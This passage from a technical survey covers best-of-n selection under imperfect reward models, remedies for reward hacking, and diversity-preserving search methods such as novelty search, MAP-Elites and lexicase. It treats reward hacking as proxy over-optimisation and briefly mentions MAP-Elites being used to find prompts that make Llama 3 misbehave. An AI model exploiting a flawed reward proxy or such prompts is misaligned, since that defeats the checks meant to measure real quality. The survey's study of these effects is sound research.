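| Regime | True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top | Effect of more samples |
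|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rising | rising | keeps helping |
| Reward hacking | rising | falling | helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | falling | rising | harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | falling | falling | harms from the start |

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose good outputs score between the 80th and 98th percentiles on the proxy, polished but wrong ones score higher, and a few excellent ones fill the top 0.01%. Count good and excellent outputs as 1 and everything else as 0. Expected quality then rises, falls, and rises again as the number of samples grows, from 0.18 with one sample to 0.71 with 10, 0.04 with 200, and 0.63 with 10,000.

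The proof uses a rule about sign changes that applies only to a fixed function, but the function here varies with n. The conclusion still holds if r(u) changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it does in the toy example.

The bottom of the ranking is also a poor guide to how best-of-n performs, because best-of-n always draws at least one sample. If r(u) is proportional to u(1 − u)⁵, true quality rises over the lowest sixth of the ranking and falls after that. This would count as reward hacking in the table, but going from one sample to two already halves expected quality.

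Khalaf and colleagues tested proxies on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 of the gold model's preferences, and added 25% label noise in half of the cases. Reward hacking was more pronounced with the noise and with less training data. In some runs true quality fell from the first extra sample, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising again. A developer therefore can't assume that a small number of samples is safe, or that a decline will continue.

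### How a small average error can do great damage

An evaluator that is accurate on nearly all outputs can still lead a search to select a bad one. Suppose an evaluator scores 99.75% of outputs exactly right but gives a perfect score to the other 0.25%, which are worthless. If no other output scores as high, the chance that best-of-n returns a worthless output is 4% with 16 samples, 22% with 100, 63% with 400 and 99% with 2,000.

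This evaluator's root mean square error, a standard measure of average error, is only 0.05. An evaluator that scored every output 0.05 too high would have the same error but cause no harm.

There is a general limit on the damage. Let ε be the root mean square error on the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as before, so the mean square error of the winner is at most nε², and its expected error is at most

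ε√n.

With ε = 0.05, that is 0.2 for 16 samples and 0.5 for 100.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this limit is nearly tight. For any large enough n, some combination of language model, evaluator and true quality makes best-of-n fall short of a good alternative by about ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a lower bound on the worst case, so best-of-n doesn't necessarily get worse at this rate with every evaluator.

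Too few samples also cause a loss, because the pool may contain nothing good. Huang and colleagues describe this with a coverage number C. If the ideal method would choose only from a set of good outputs, keeping their original proportions, and a single sample has probability p of being in that set, then C is 1/p. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total shortfall of best-of-n is at most

C/n + ε√n.

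As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The best compromise is an n of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a worst-case shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). The theoretical limit for any method is about ε√C. With C = 1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.01 and the limit is about 0.001, so even the best n can leave a worst-case shortfall ten times the theoretical limit.

Tuning n works much better when answers are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues show that a well-chosen n then gets close to the theoretical limit.

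### Remedies and the data they need

Every remedy here reduces the influence of doubtful high scores, but each needs different information about true quality.

| Remedy | How it works | Data on true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned n | stops sampling before the damage outweighs the gain | outputs with both proxy and true scores |
| Soft best-of-n | picks from the pool by a lottery that favours high scorers | the same, to set the temperature |
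| Pessimistic sampling | limits how much more likely any output can become | none to run, some to choose its setting |
| Penalty on unfamiliar outputs | lowers the score of atypical outputs | none to train, some to choose the size of the penalty |
| Ensemble of reward models | combines several scores | none for a plain average, a small checked set for tuned weights |

#### Tuning the number of samples

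HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the n at which true quality stops rising. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the point where

∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

In their toy example, the method finds the correct stopping point. But it relies on the theorem that true quality turns at most once, so it could settle on the wrong point in the case with two turns. A simpler check is to use the same data to calculate expected quality for every n in the range and take the best, which still works when the curve turns more than once.

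The true scores can come from people, an automatic check or a judge too expensive to use on every sample. Huang and colleagues point out that the best n may differ between prompts, and nobody can know it in advance for a new prompt. A single tuned n can therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

#### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and chooses one by Boltzmann selection, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ is one divided by the temperature. The highest-scoring output is therefore not always chosen, even when n is large.

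The size of an output's lead affects its chance of winning the lottery when the lottery uses raw scores, but not when it uses percentiles. With raw scores and λ at 1, an output that scores 10 points above the other 99 in its pool, which are tied, wins 99.6% of the time. With percentiles from 0 to 1 and λ at 5, the top output wins about 5% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after deliberately reversing the proxy's ranking at the top end. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% in expected reward from about 50 samples on. With trained proxies, it matched the peak of ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level. These results used the best λ, which can't be found without true scores, and the single-turn theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n.

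A related method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples each time and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For uniformly distributed scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy score. This efficiency applies to the proxy score, not to true quality, so the method still needs tuning against true quality.

#### Limiting how far selection can go

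In ordinary best-of-n, n controls both how many good outputs are available and how strongly selection favours the highest score. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

and chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts outputs at random in proportion to their weights. A larger β makes it more cautious. For four outputs scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with β at 0.2, the selection chances are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%.

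The weight grows linearly with the score, and β caps it, so drawing more samples can't keep shifting the choice towards rare outputs with extreme scores. With a suitable β, the algorithm reaches the theoretical limit of about ε√C, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

The measured gains were much smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy compared with a single answer.

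| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented a real loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the others. Results were similar on MATH and on mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. Pessimism had several higher averages, but the margins of error overlapped. The choice of reward model mattered more than the selection rule. Huang and colleagues expected small gains on these tasks because the answers are either right or wrong and best-of-n can already do well.

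#### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

The Bayesian correction for outputs A and B showed why a reliable score can deserve more trust than a higher one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar idea to each output separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the score:

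adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error.

The network learns from the language model's own answers to training questions, without labels for which are correct. Yu and colleagues trained it only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at 512 samples.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
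|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model gained 9.6 percentage points at 512 samples. The gain was 3.3 points over best-of-n stopped at its own best n, which is a fairer comparison. On the two harder sets, adding the reward model's score, which was supposed to measure quality, made selection worse than using the penalty alone.

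In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer also ignored the required format for the final number, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Part of the improvement may therefore come from checking the format, which a few lines of code could do.

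The larger networks predicted the reward model's representations with about half the error of the small ones, but they were less useful. Accuracy at 512 samples was 78% to 80% with the larger networks, compared with 81% to 82% with the small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also learned to predict unusual answers, which weakened the warning signal. Using a random network as the target instead of the reward model also worked poorly, with accuracy of at most 75% at 512 samples.

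The penalty makes sense if unfamiliar answers are more likely to be wrong than brilliant. That is a reasonable assumption for school mathematics, but it is riskier in a search for new discoveries, because a program that beats a long-standing record may well look unlike anything in the predictor's training data.

#### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores cancels some of the error. In the standard normal model, the best of 100 outputs has an expected quality of 1.77 with one reward model and 2.24 with the average of four. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of four gives only 1.97, and adding more reward models cannot raise it above 2.05.

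With heavy-tailed errors, the median is safer than the average. Under the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, a single error exceeds 10 about once in 200 outputs. The average of three independent errors exceeds 10 about once in 600, because one huge error is enough to push it that high. The median exceeds 10 only about once in 14,000, because at least two of the three evaluators have to make the same large mistake. Evaluators trained on similar data may make the same mistake far more often.

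Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines reward models with generative models and uses a small set of samples of known quality to set each model's weight. Its calibrated ensemble kept improving with more samples and beat best-of-n with various reward models. The correlation between the models' errors was again a key factor.

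## Selection rules that keep different kinds of candidate

Suppose a search for fast robots has 80 candidates, half on wheels and half on legs. The wheeled robots score 5 and the legged ones score 3. Under two-candidate tournaments, the expected number of legged robots falls from 40 to 20 after one round, 5 after two and less than one after three. They would disappear just as fast even if a few more improvements could have raised their score to 8. The rule compares only scores, which don't indicate which candidates are similar. Even if both kinds scored the same, random drift would eventually remove one.

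*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an earlier project that evolved soft robots of many shapes. The variety came from separate runs, and most robots within any one run looked alike.

Losing a kind of candidate does the most harm when search has to go through low-scoring candidates to reach the best solution. Researchers call such problems deceptive. For example, a simulated two-legged robot usually falls over when it starts to swing its legs. A score for distance travelled may therefore favour robots that topple forwards, although only those that swing their legs can develop into walkers.

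### Competition among similar candidates

Fitness sharing lowers a candidate's score when many others resemble it. The rule divides each score by a crowding total:

shared score = score / Σ s(d).

The sum runs over the whole population, including the candidate itself. The function s(d) is 1 for an identical candidate and falls to 0 at a distance the designer chooses. If all wheeled robots count as identical to each other, and all legged ones do too, each robot's total is the number of robots of its kind. Under proportionate selection, the population then settles at 50 wheeled robots and 30 legged ones, because 5/50 equals 3/30.

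The designer has to decide what counts as similar. If similarity is measured by program text, sharing may protect two programs as different kinds even though they do the same thing. Sharing also gives little protection to kinds that score poorly. If the legged robots scored 0.1 instead of 3, their fair share would be fewer than two places out of 80, and drift could easily remove them.

In crowding, a child competes for a place only with the most similar member of the population, or in some versions with its own parent, so a new wheeled robot can't replace a legged one. This protects a kind however badly it scores, as long as the measure of similarity is right. But crowding does nothing to encourage new kinds.

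When the candidates are programs scored on a set of tests, implicit fitness sharing doesn't need a measure of distance between them. Each test is worth one point, split equally among the programs that pass it. Suppose nine programs pass tests A and B, and a tenth passes only test C. If the score is the number of tests passed, each of the nine gets 2 and the tenth gets 1. With sharing, each of the nine gets 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22, and the tenth gets 1.

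A search can keep candidates apart without measuring similarity by running several populations, called islands, side by side. Each island can settle on a different kind of candidate. The search occasionally copies a few good candidates from one island to another so that improvements can spread. If each island has a 20% chance of settling on the right kind, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten does.

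Migration must be rare for islands to keep different kinds of candidate. A superior migrant can take over an island of 100 within about nine rounds of two-candidate tournaments, so migration every few rounds would turn the islands into nearly one large population. Islands also help little when the score favors the wrong candidates in the same way on every island, because all ten populations can converge on the same local optimum.

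### Selecting on several scores

Pareto selection compares candidates on several scores without adding the scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose program X passes 90% of its tests in 10 seconds, Y passes 70% in 1 second, and Z passes 65% in 3 seconds. Y dominates Z, but neither X nor Y dominates the other, so the rule keeps both. The candidates that nothing dominates form the Pareto front.

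Keeping every candidate on the Pareto front is useful when designers don't know how much speed they would give up for accuracy. But the front grows quickly with the number of scores. Among 100 random candidates with two independent scores, about 5 are on the front. With ten independent scores, about 94 are, so the rule removes only about 6. The front can also include useless extremes. A program that stops immediately may have the shortest running time, in which case no slower program can dominate it.

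Some methods use variety as one of the scores. One of them, MOLE, scores candidates on performance and on distance from other candidates. Mouret and Clune point out that this method can lose improvements it was supposed to keep. If a new design is the best yet of a mediocre and crowded kind, it does badly on both scores, and the search discards it.

### Searching for novelty alone

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the score during selection. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

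novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i), for i from 1 to k.

The distance compares candidates' behaviour, and the designer chooses how to describe that behaviour. The search checks each candidate against the goal only to know when to stop. Lehman and Stanley hoped that a search that collects new behaviours would also collect the stepping stones to the goal, since any new behaviour might be one.

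They tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The ordinary search scored a robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search scored it by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots. A third version selected at random. The three versions were otherwise the same, and each ran 40 times per maze.

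| Maze and rule | Runs that solved it | Average evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, closeness to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium, novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium, random selection | 21 of 40 | not reported |
| Hard, closeness to goal | 3 of 40 | not reported |
| Hard, novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Hard, random selection | 4 of 40 | not reported |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. The underlying algorithm, NEAT, already used fitness sharing, so sharing didn't prevent this failure. Each run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, so restarting until a run succeeded would have taken the goal-based search about 3 million evaluations per success, compared with about 42,000 for novelty search.

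The result also held on a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, while robots selected by distance score travelled 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best selected by distance score travelled 6.8 metres.

A search that rewards every new behaviour could fill its archive with useless ones. Lehman and Stanley produced this failure by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then be novel by wandering off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs and the ordinary search in 2, which is not a significant difference. Novelty search apparently needs an environment that limits the number of ways to be different, as the walls had done.

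Surprise search also succeeds less often on harder mazes. In a later set of experiments, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), the number of successful runs fell from 49 on the medium maze to 39 on a very hard one and 24 on an extremely hard one. The best number of neighbours changed from 15 to 10, so this setting needed tuning.

A minimum score for entering the archive would keep out some of the junk, but it could also bring back the original problem. On the hard maze, a robot has to pass through places far from the goal before it can reach it, and a strict minimum on closeness would reject the robots in those places. An alternative is to judge each candidate's quality only against similar candidates. Lehman and Stanley argued for this using the example of animals, where comparing the speed of butterflies and bacteria with that of bears and badgers would not find the fastest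 of each.

### The best candidate of each kind

MAP-Elites is the simplest method built on that idea. The designer chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell of the grid holds the best candidate found so far with those features, called the elite. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
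2. Measure the copy's score and features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or the copy beats the elite there.

A low-scoring candidate can survive for the whole run if the search finds nothing better for its cell. Methods that look for the best candidate of each kind are called quality-diversity methods. They also give the designer a map of how performance depends on the features. In the soft-robot project, evolution rarely used a stiff, bone-like material. Rewarding the material directly might have led to too much of it, and nobody knew how much was right. A grid with bone content as a feature would show the best robot at each level.

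Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a version of novelty search with competition between neighbours, and random sampling. The task was for a neural network to decide whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both its left and right sides. The features were the network's connection cost and how clearly it divided into modules. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations.

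MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks. It also found the best single network, although only the ordinary algorithm was designed purely to do that. Mouret and Clune think the task is deceptive, which would explain the result. They traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through many distant parts of the grid, so networks of one kind had served as stepping stones to another. Their paper was an early draft, and they warned that the data were preliminary and might change.

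The choice of features matters a great deal in the number-set task, where the aim was a large set of numbers from 1 to 9 with no evenly spaced triple. The starting candidates included A (1, 2, 4, 5), which scores 4 but can't grow, B (2, 4, 8), which scores 3, and C (3, 7), which scores 2. The generator adds one number at a time. Suppose the grid has two cells, one for sets that contain the number 5 and one for sets that don't. A takes the first cell and B takes the second, so A no longer eliminates B. The generator can then add 1, 7 or 9 to B. If it adds 1 or 9, the search can go on to reach the maximum score of 5, but if it adds 7, the search gets stuck at 4. The search therefore reaches the maximum in two runs out of three, whereas the greedy rule never did.

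Now suppose the cells depend on whether a set contains the number 2. A and B both contain it, so A wins that cell and B is discarded. C takes the other cell. No valid set of five numbers contains both 3 and 7, so the search can't succeed however long it runs. The features determine which candidates compete, so choosing the features is a form of selection that happens before the search starts.

A rough feature may be good enough for telling candidates apart, as long as it separates those that lead to different places. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into grids of 24 different sizes and treated robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even a grid of four squares worked, and across all sizes only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats robots in opposite corners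 as the same if they are equally far away, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Choosing a suitable feature for a new problem takes some luck or some knowledge of the problem.

Keeping many kinds of candidate also takes more evaluations. Mouret and Clune's grid had 512 × 512 cells, or 262,144, and each filled cell takes at least one evaluation. If only one of 1,000 elites can lead to the best solution, only 0.1% of new candidates in each round of draws will descend directly from it. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, concedes that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. Elites have a lot in common in their underlying descriptions, even when they behave differently, so his remedy is a generator that uses those common patterns to fill the grid with fewer attempts.

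Another reply is that MAP-Elites won the comparison at equal numbers of evaluations, even on the best single network. That reply only covers deceptive problems, though. Where every improvement raises the score, effort spent on weak cells is mostly wasted. People still use the method despite this waste. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, lists AlphaEvolve and Meta's search for prompts that make Llama 3 misbehave among recent uses of the method.

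### One test at a time

Lexicase selection uses a program's result on each test case separately, so it needs no features or distances. To choose a parent, it puts the test cases in random order and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then only those of them with the lowest error on the second, and continues until one program is left. If several survive every case, it picks one at random. It uses a new random order for each parent.

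Take one generalist that is slightly wrong on every case and three specialists that are each perfect on one:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total error | Chance under lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Specialist P | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Specialist Q | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Specialist R | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 33% |

A rule based on total error prefers the generalist by a wide margin. Lexicase never selects it, because one of the specialists has an error of 0 on whichever case comes first. Rejecting the generalist is sensible if a nearly correct program is worthless and a specialist contains a piece of correct logic that other programs can build on, but less so if small errors on every case are acceptable.

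When errors are decimal numbers, exact ties are rare, so the first case usually decides which program is selected. Epsilon-lexicase therefore also keeps programs whose error is within a tolerance, ε, of the best. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the original way of setting ε, using the median absolute deviation, a measure of the spread of errors on a case. In the example, the median error on each case is 3, and the median distance from it is 2, so ε is 2. The generalist now survives whichever case comes first, the specialist that survives with it is eliminated on the next case, and the generalist wins every time. A tolerance of 1 is enough to reverse the result completely.

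Population size also affects which candidates lexicase selects, and *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) calls it a "hidden" parameter of the method. Suppose a program is best on only one of 200 cases. That case comes first in one shuffle out of 200 on average, so the program has a 99% chance of becoming a parent at least once in 1,000 draws, but only a 39% chance in 100 draws.

The choice of tests affects which kinds of program lexicase keeps, just as the choice of features does in a grid. If 100 of the 200 cases check the same behaviour, one of them comes first half the time, and programs good at that behaviour get half the places. Lexicase can also collapse onto one kind of program, which researchers call hyperselection.

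### How lexicase compares with tournaments

Lexicase has done well in program synthesis, where evolution builds a program from examples of inputs and outputs. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* reports that lexicase beat other rules, including tournaments, on two standard problem sets and tends to keep more programs with distinct patterns of errors.

In *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023) ran four selection rules on six such problems. They also tried down-sampling, in which each generation uses only some of the test cases. Every run had the same limit of 60 million program executions, which allows 300 generations of 1,000 programs with all 200 cases, or nearly 20 times as many generations with 10 cases.

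Random down-sampling picks the 10 cases by chance, while informed down-sampling runs a few programs on all the cases every 100 generations, then chooses cases that different programs solve, to avoid near-duplicates. A run counted as a success only if its program also passed 1,000 unseen tests. The table shows total successes across the six problems, out of 300 runs.

| Selection rule | All 200 cases | 10 random cases | 10 informed cases |
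|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 0 | 25 | 19 |
| Tournament of 30 | 16 | 118 | 129 |
| Implicit sharing with tournament of 30 | 16 | 83 | 149 |
| Lexicase | 71 | 154 | 201 |

Lexicase had the higher total in every column. But a tournament on 10 random cases solved far more than lexicase on all 200, so how the search used its budget mattered at least as much as the selection rule. Tournaments also did better on some individual problems. On a problem about counting odd numbers, tournaments had 31 successes out of 50 with random down-sampling, while lexicase had only 10. With informed cases, lexicase rose to 49 and tournaments to 34.

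Lexicase probably depends more on which cases are present. A specialist in one case can win on that case only when the sample includes it, which happens in 5% of generations if the sample is random. Boldi and colleagues found that informed sampling did significantly better than random sampling with lexicase and implicit sharing, but not with tournaments of 30 or proportionate selection. They suggest that a varied population makes better use of varied tests and of the extra generations.

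Weak selection pressure did not replace a rule that keeps different kinds of candidate. With random down-sampling, 3 of 300 runs succeeded using tournaments of two, compared with 118 using tournaments of 30. Small tournaments keep more variety, but indiscriminately. The study covered only six problems and one programming system, and Boldi and colleagues note that down-sampling has done harm elsewhere, when tests conflicted or few overlapped.

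In symbolic regression, where programs are formulas that predict numbers, the advantage is smaller. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) found epsilon-lexicase better than a Pareto-style tournament on 10 datasets and worse on 2, and better than another Pareto method on 13 and worse on 5. The Pareto-style tournament was much faster, partly because it chose smaller formulas as parents, whose offspring took less time to evaluate.

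Lexicase can be slow because choosing a single parent may mean comparing the whole population on many cases. *Batch Tournament Selection for Genetic Programming* (de Melo, Vargas and Banzhaf, 2019) replaces it with ordinary tournaments, each judged on a small batch of cases. On eight regression datasets, this was up to 25 times as fast, with similar errors and almost the same diversity. Much of lexicase's benefit may therefore come from changing the basis of comparison from one parent to the next, which doesn't require its elaborate filter. Batch size still matters. In the example with the generalist, the generalist beats any specialist even when a batch has only two cases.

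### Selection rules that language models wrote

A language model can also write the selection rule. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four older or smaller OpenAI models to choose and program a suitable rule for symbolic regression. Without access to research papers, three of the models wrote tournament selection every time, while GPT-5 mini chose epsilon-lexicase in most attempts. With nine papers to consult, the other three mostly switched to epsilon-lexicase or plain lexicase. The best setup, GPT-5 mini with the papers, chose epsilon-lexicase in all 126 attempts. Its rules did about as well as a hand-written epsilon-lexicase rule on six problems and generally better than a three-candidate tournament. The experiment tested the models' ability to find and apply known advice more than their ability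 to invent new rules.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested new selection rules written by eight language models. Each model wrote ten rules from a short description of the task, with no examples or feedback. Each rule ran 60 times, once on each of five splits of twelve datasets. The figures are median R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula explains, so 1 is perfect.

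| Rule | Training data | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic epsilon-lexicase | 0.864 | 0.643 |
| Tournament of five | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| Average of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten rules | 0.804 | 0.588 |
| Best of all 80 generated rules | 0.880 (Kimi K2.5) | 0.637 (GPT-5.4) |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the best generated rule beat lexicase, but it did so only on the training data. Because that rule was the best of 80, its score is probably somewhat inflated. None of Kimi K2.5's ten rules had a median above 0.606 on unseen data. Even when one of the strongest models wrote the rules, a typical one did slightly worse than a plain tournament.

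For each of the eight models, Zhang and colleagues examined the rule that scored best on the training data. All eight rules changed their behaviour during the run, and six rewarded candidates for differing from the rest. Kimi K2.5's rule gives novelty all the weight at the start and shifts it steadily to accuracy, apart from a small constant bonus for short formulas. Meanwhile, its tournaments grow from two entrants to eight, and it puts increasing weight on the cases where the formulas' errors differ most. The prompt included a request for creativity and supplied the error on every case, but it didn't mention diversity.

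## How much selection contributes to program search with language models

Random mutation almost never writes a working program from scratch, so a genetic algorithm has to build on its survivors. A language model can often write a decent program from a description of the task alone. The results of a program search that uses a language model may therefore come mostly from the model's fresh drafts, with the archive and the parent rule adding little. The obvious way to test this is to compare the search with best-of-n sampling on the same budget.

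Beating best-of-n doesn't prove that choosing parents by score improved the results. The loop also shows the model an earlier program, usually with feedback on it, and that could help even if the search picked the program at random. Most of the studies so far compare the full loop with fresh sampling, which doesn't separate these two effects.

### ShinkaEvolve's parent rule

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source program search from the company Sakana AI, designed to need few evaluations. It divides its programs into islands, picks an island at random and then picks a parent within it. Under its main rule, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

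w = σ(λ(F − median score)) × 1/(1 + N).

Here F is the program's score, N is the number of children it already has, and λ sets the selection pressure. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median score. The table shows three programs with λ = 1.

| Program | Score | Chance if none has children | Children so far | Chance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 53% | 9 | 12% |
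| B | 3 | 30% | 0 | 69% |
| C | 2 | 16% | 1 | 19% |

Since σ never exceeds 1, a program that scores far above the rest gets at most twice the weight of a median program with the same number of children. Its first child halves its weight. With a large λ, the rule almost never picks programs from the bottom half of the island and spreads its attempts over the top half.

ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicates before running them. It converts each new program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. Rejecting a duplicate avoids an evaluation, although the model has already written the program.

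Lange and colleagues tested these choices on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Their parent rule beat hill climbing, which always edits the best program. Hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, much as the greedy rule did in the number-set example. Random search did worst. It seems to be the condition they define as best-of-N, in which every attempt edits the initial program without feedback. Rejecting near-duplicates also helped substantially, but adding a language-model judge to the similarity threshold brought little further improvement.

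The ablation supports spreading attempts over several good parent programs. It is weaker evidence about sampling new programs from the task description alone, because in its version of best-of-N, the model only edits one starting program.

### More runs or longer runs

Comparisons between search methods also depend on how many times each one runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to run three strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each strategy on each task. The strategies were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, an adaptive method. The researchers used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs of any length.

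The ranking changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, where programs plan cheap ways to broadcast data, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. On Heilbronn, a geometry task, AdaEvolve came first with one run and EvoX came first with 40.

Taking the best of many runs favours the more variable method, just as large tournaments favoured the riskier of two programs. Suppose one method's final scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. The first method has the higher expected score on a single run. But if scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 40 runs is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 12.2 for the first method and 13.3 for the second.

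The best way to divide a budget between runs and iterations varied too. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, a task about scheduling work on language-model servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. In some cases, though, the best split was barely better than the others. EvoX's expected score on PRISM was 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with 40, so almost any split would have worked about as well.

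*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) treats best-of-n as one end of a range of search methods. Its search always edits the best program so far and divides C model calls into T generations of N children each. Setting T to 1 gives best-of-n, and setting N to 1 gives a single chain of edits. With 128 calls, the best split beat best-of-n by up to 0.119 on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The researchers picked that split after seeing the results for all of them, so users should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

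Gideoni, Risi and Gal express a more sceptical view in the title of another 2026 paper, *Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution*. Oved and colleagues cite it among studies of how to spend a fixed sampling or search budget.

### The comparison in tokens

Comparing strategies at equal numbers of proposals favours evolution, because its prompts are longer. They contain the parent and part of the archive, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (October 2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, using 600 logged runs of the same three strategies on the same five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent sample between 4,100 and 6,000, so for the same number of proposals,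 evolution used about six times as many tokens.

The next table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three strategies. The last column repeats the equal-token comparison with a different model.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal proposals | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Other model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 | 1.17 to 1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
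| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 | 1.53 to 1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.15 to 1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 to 1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

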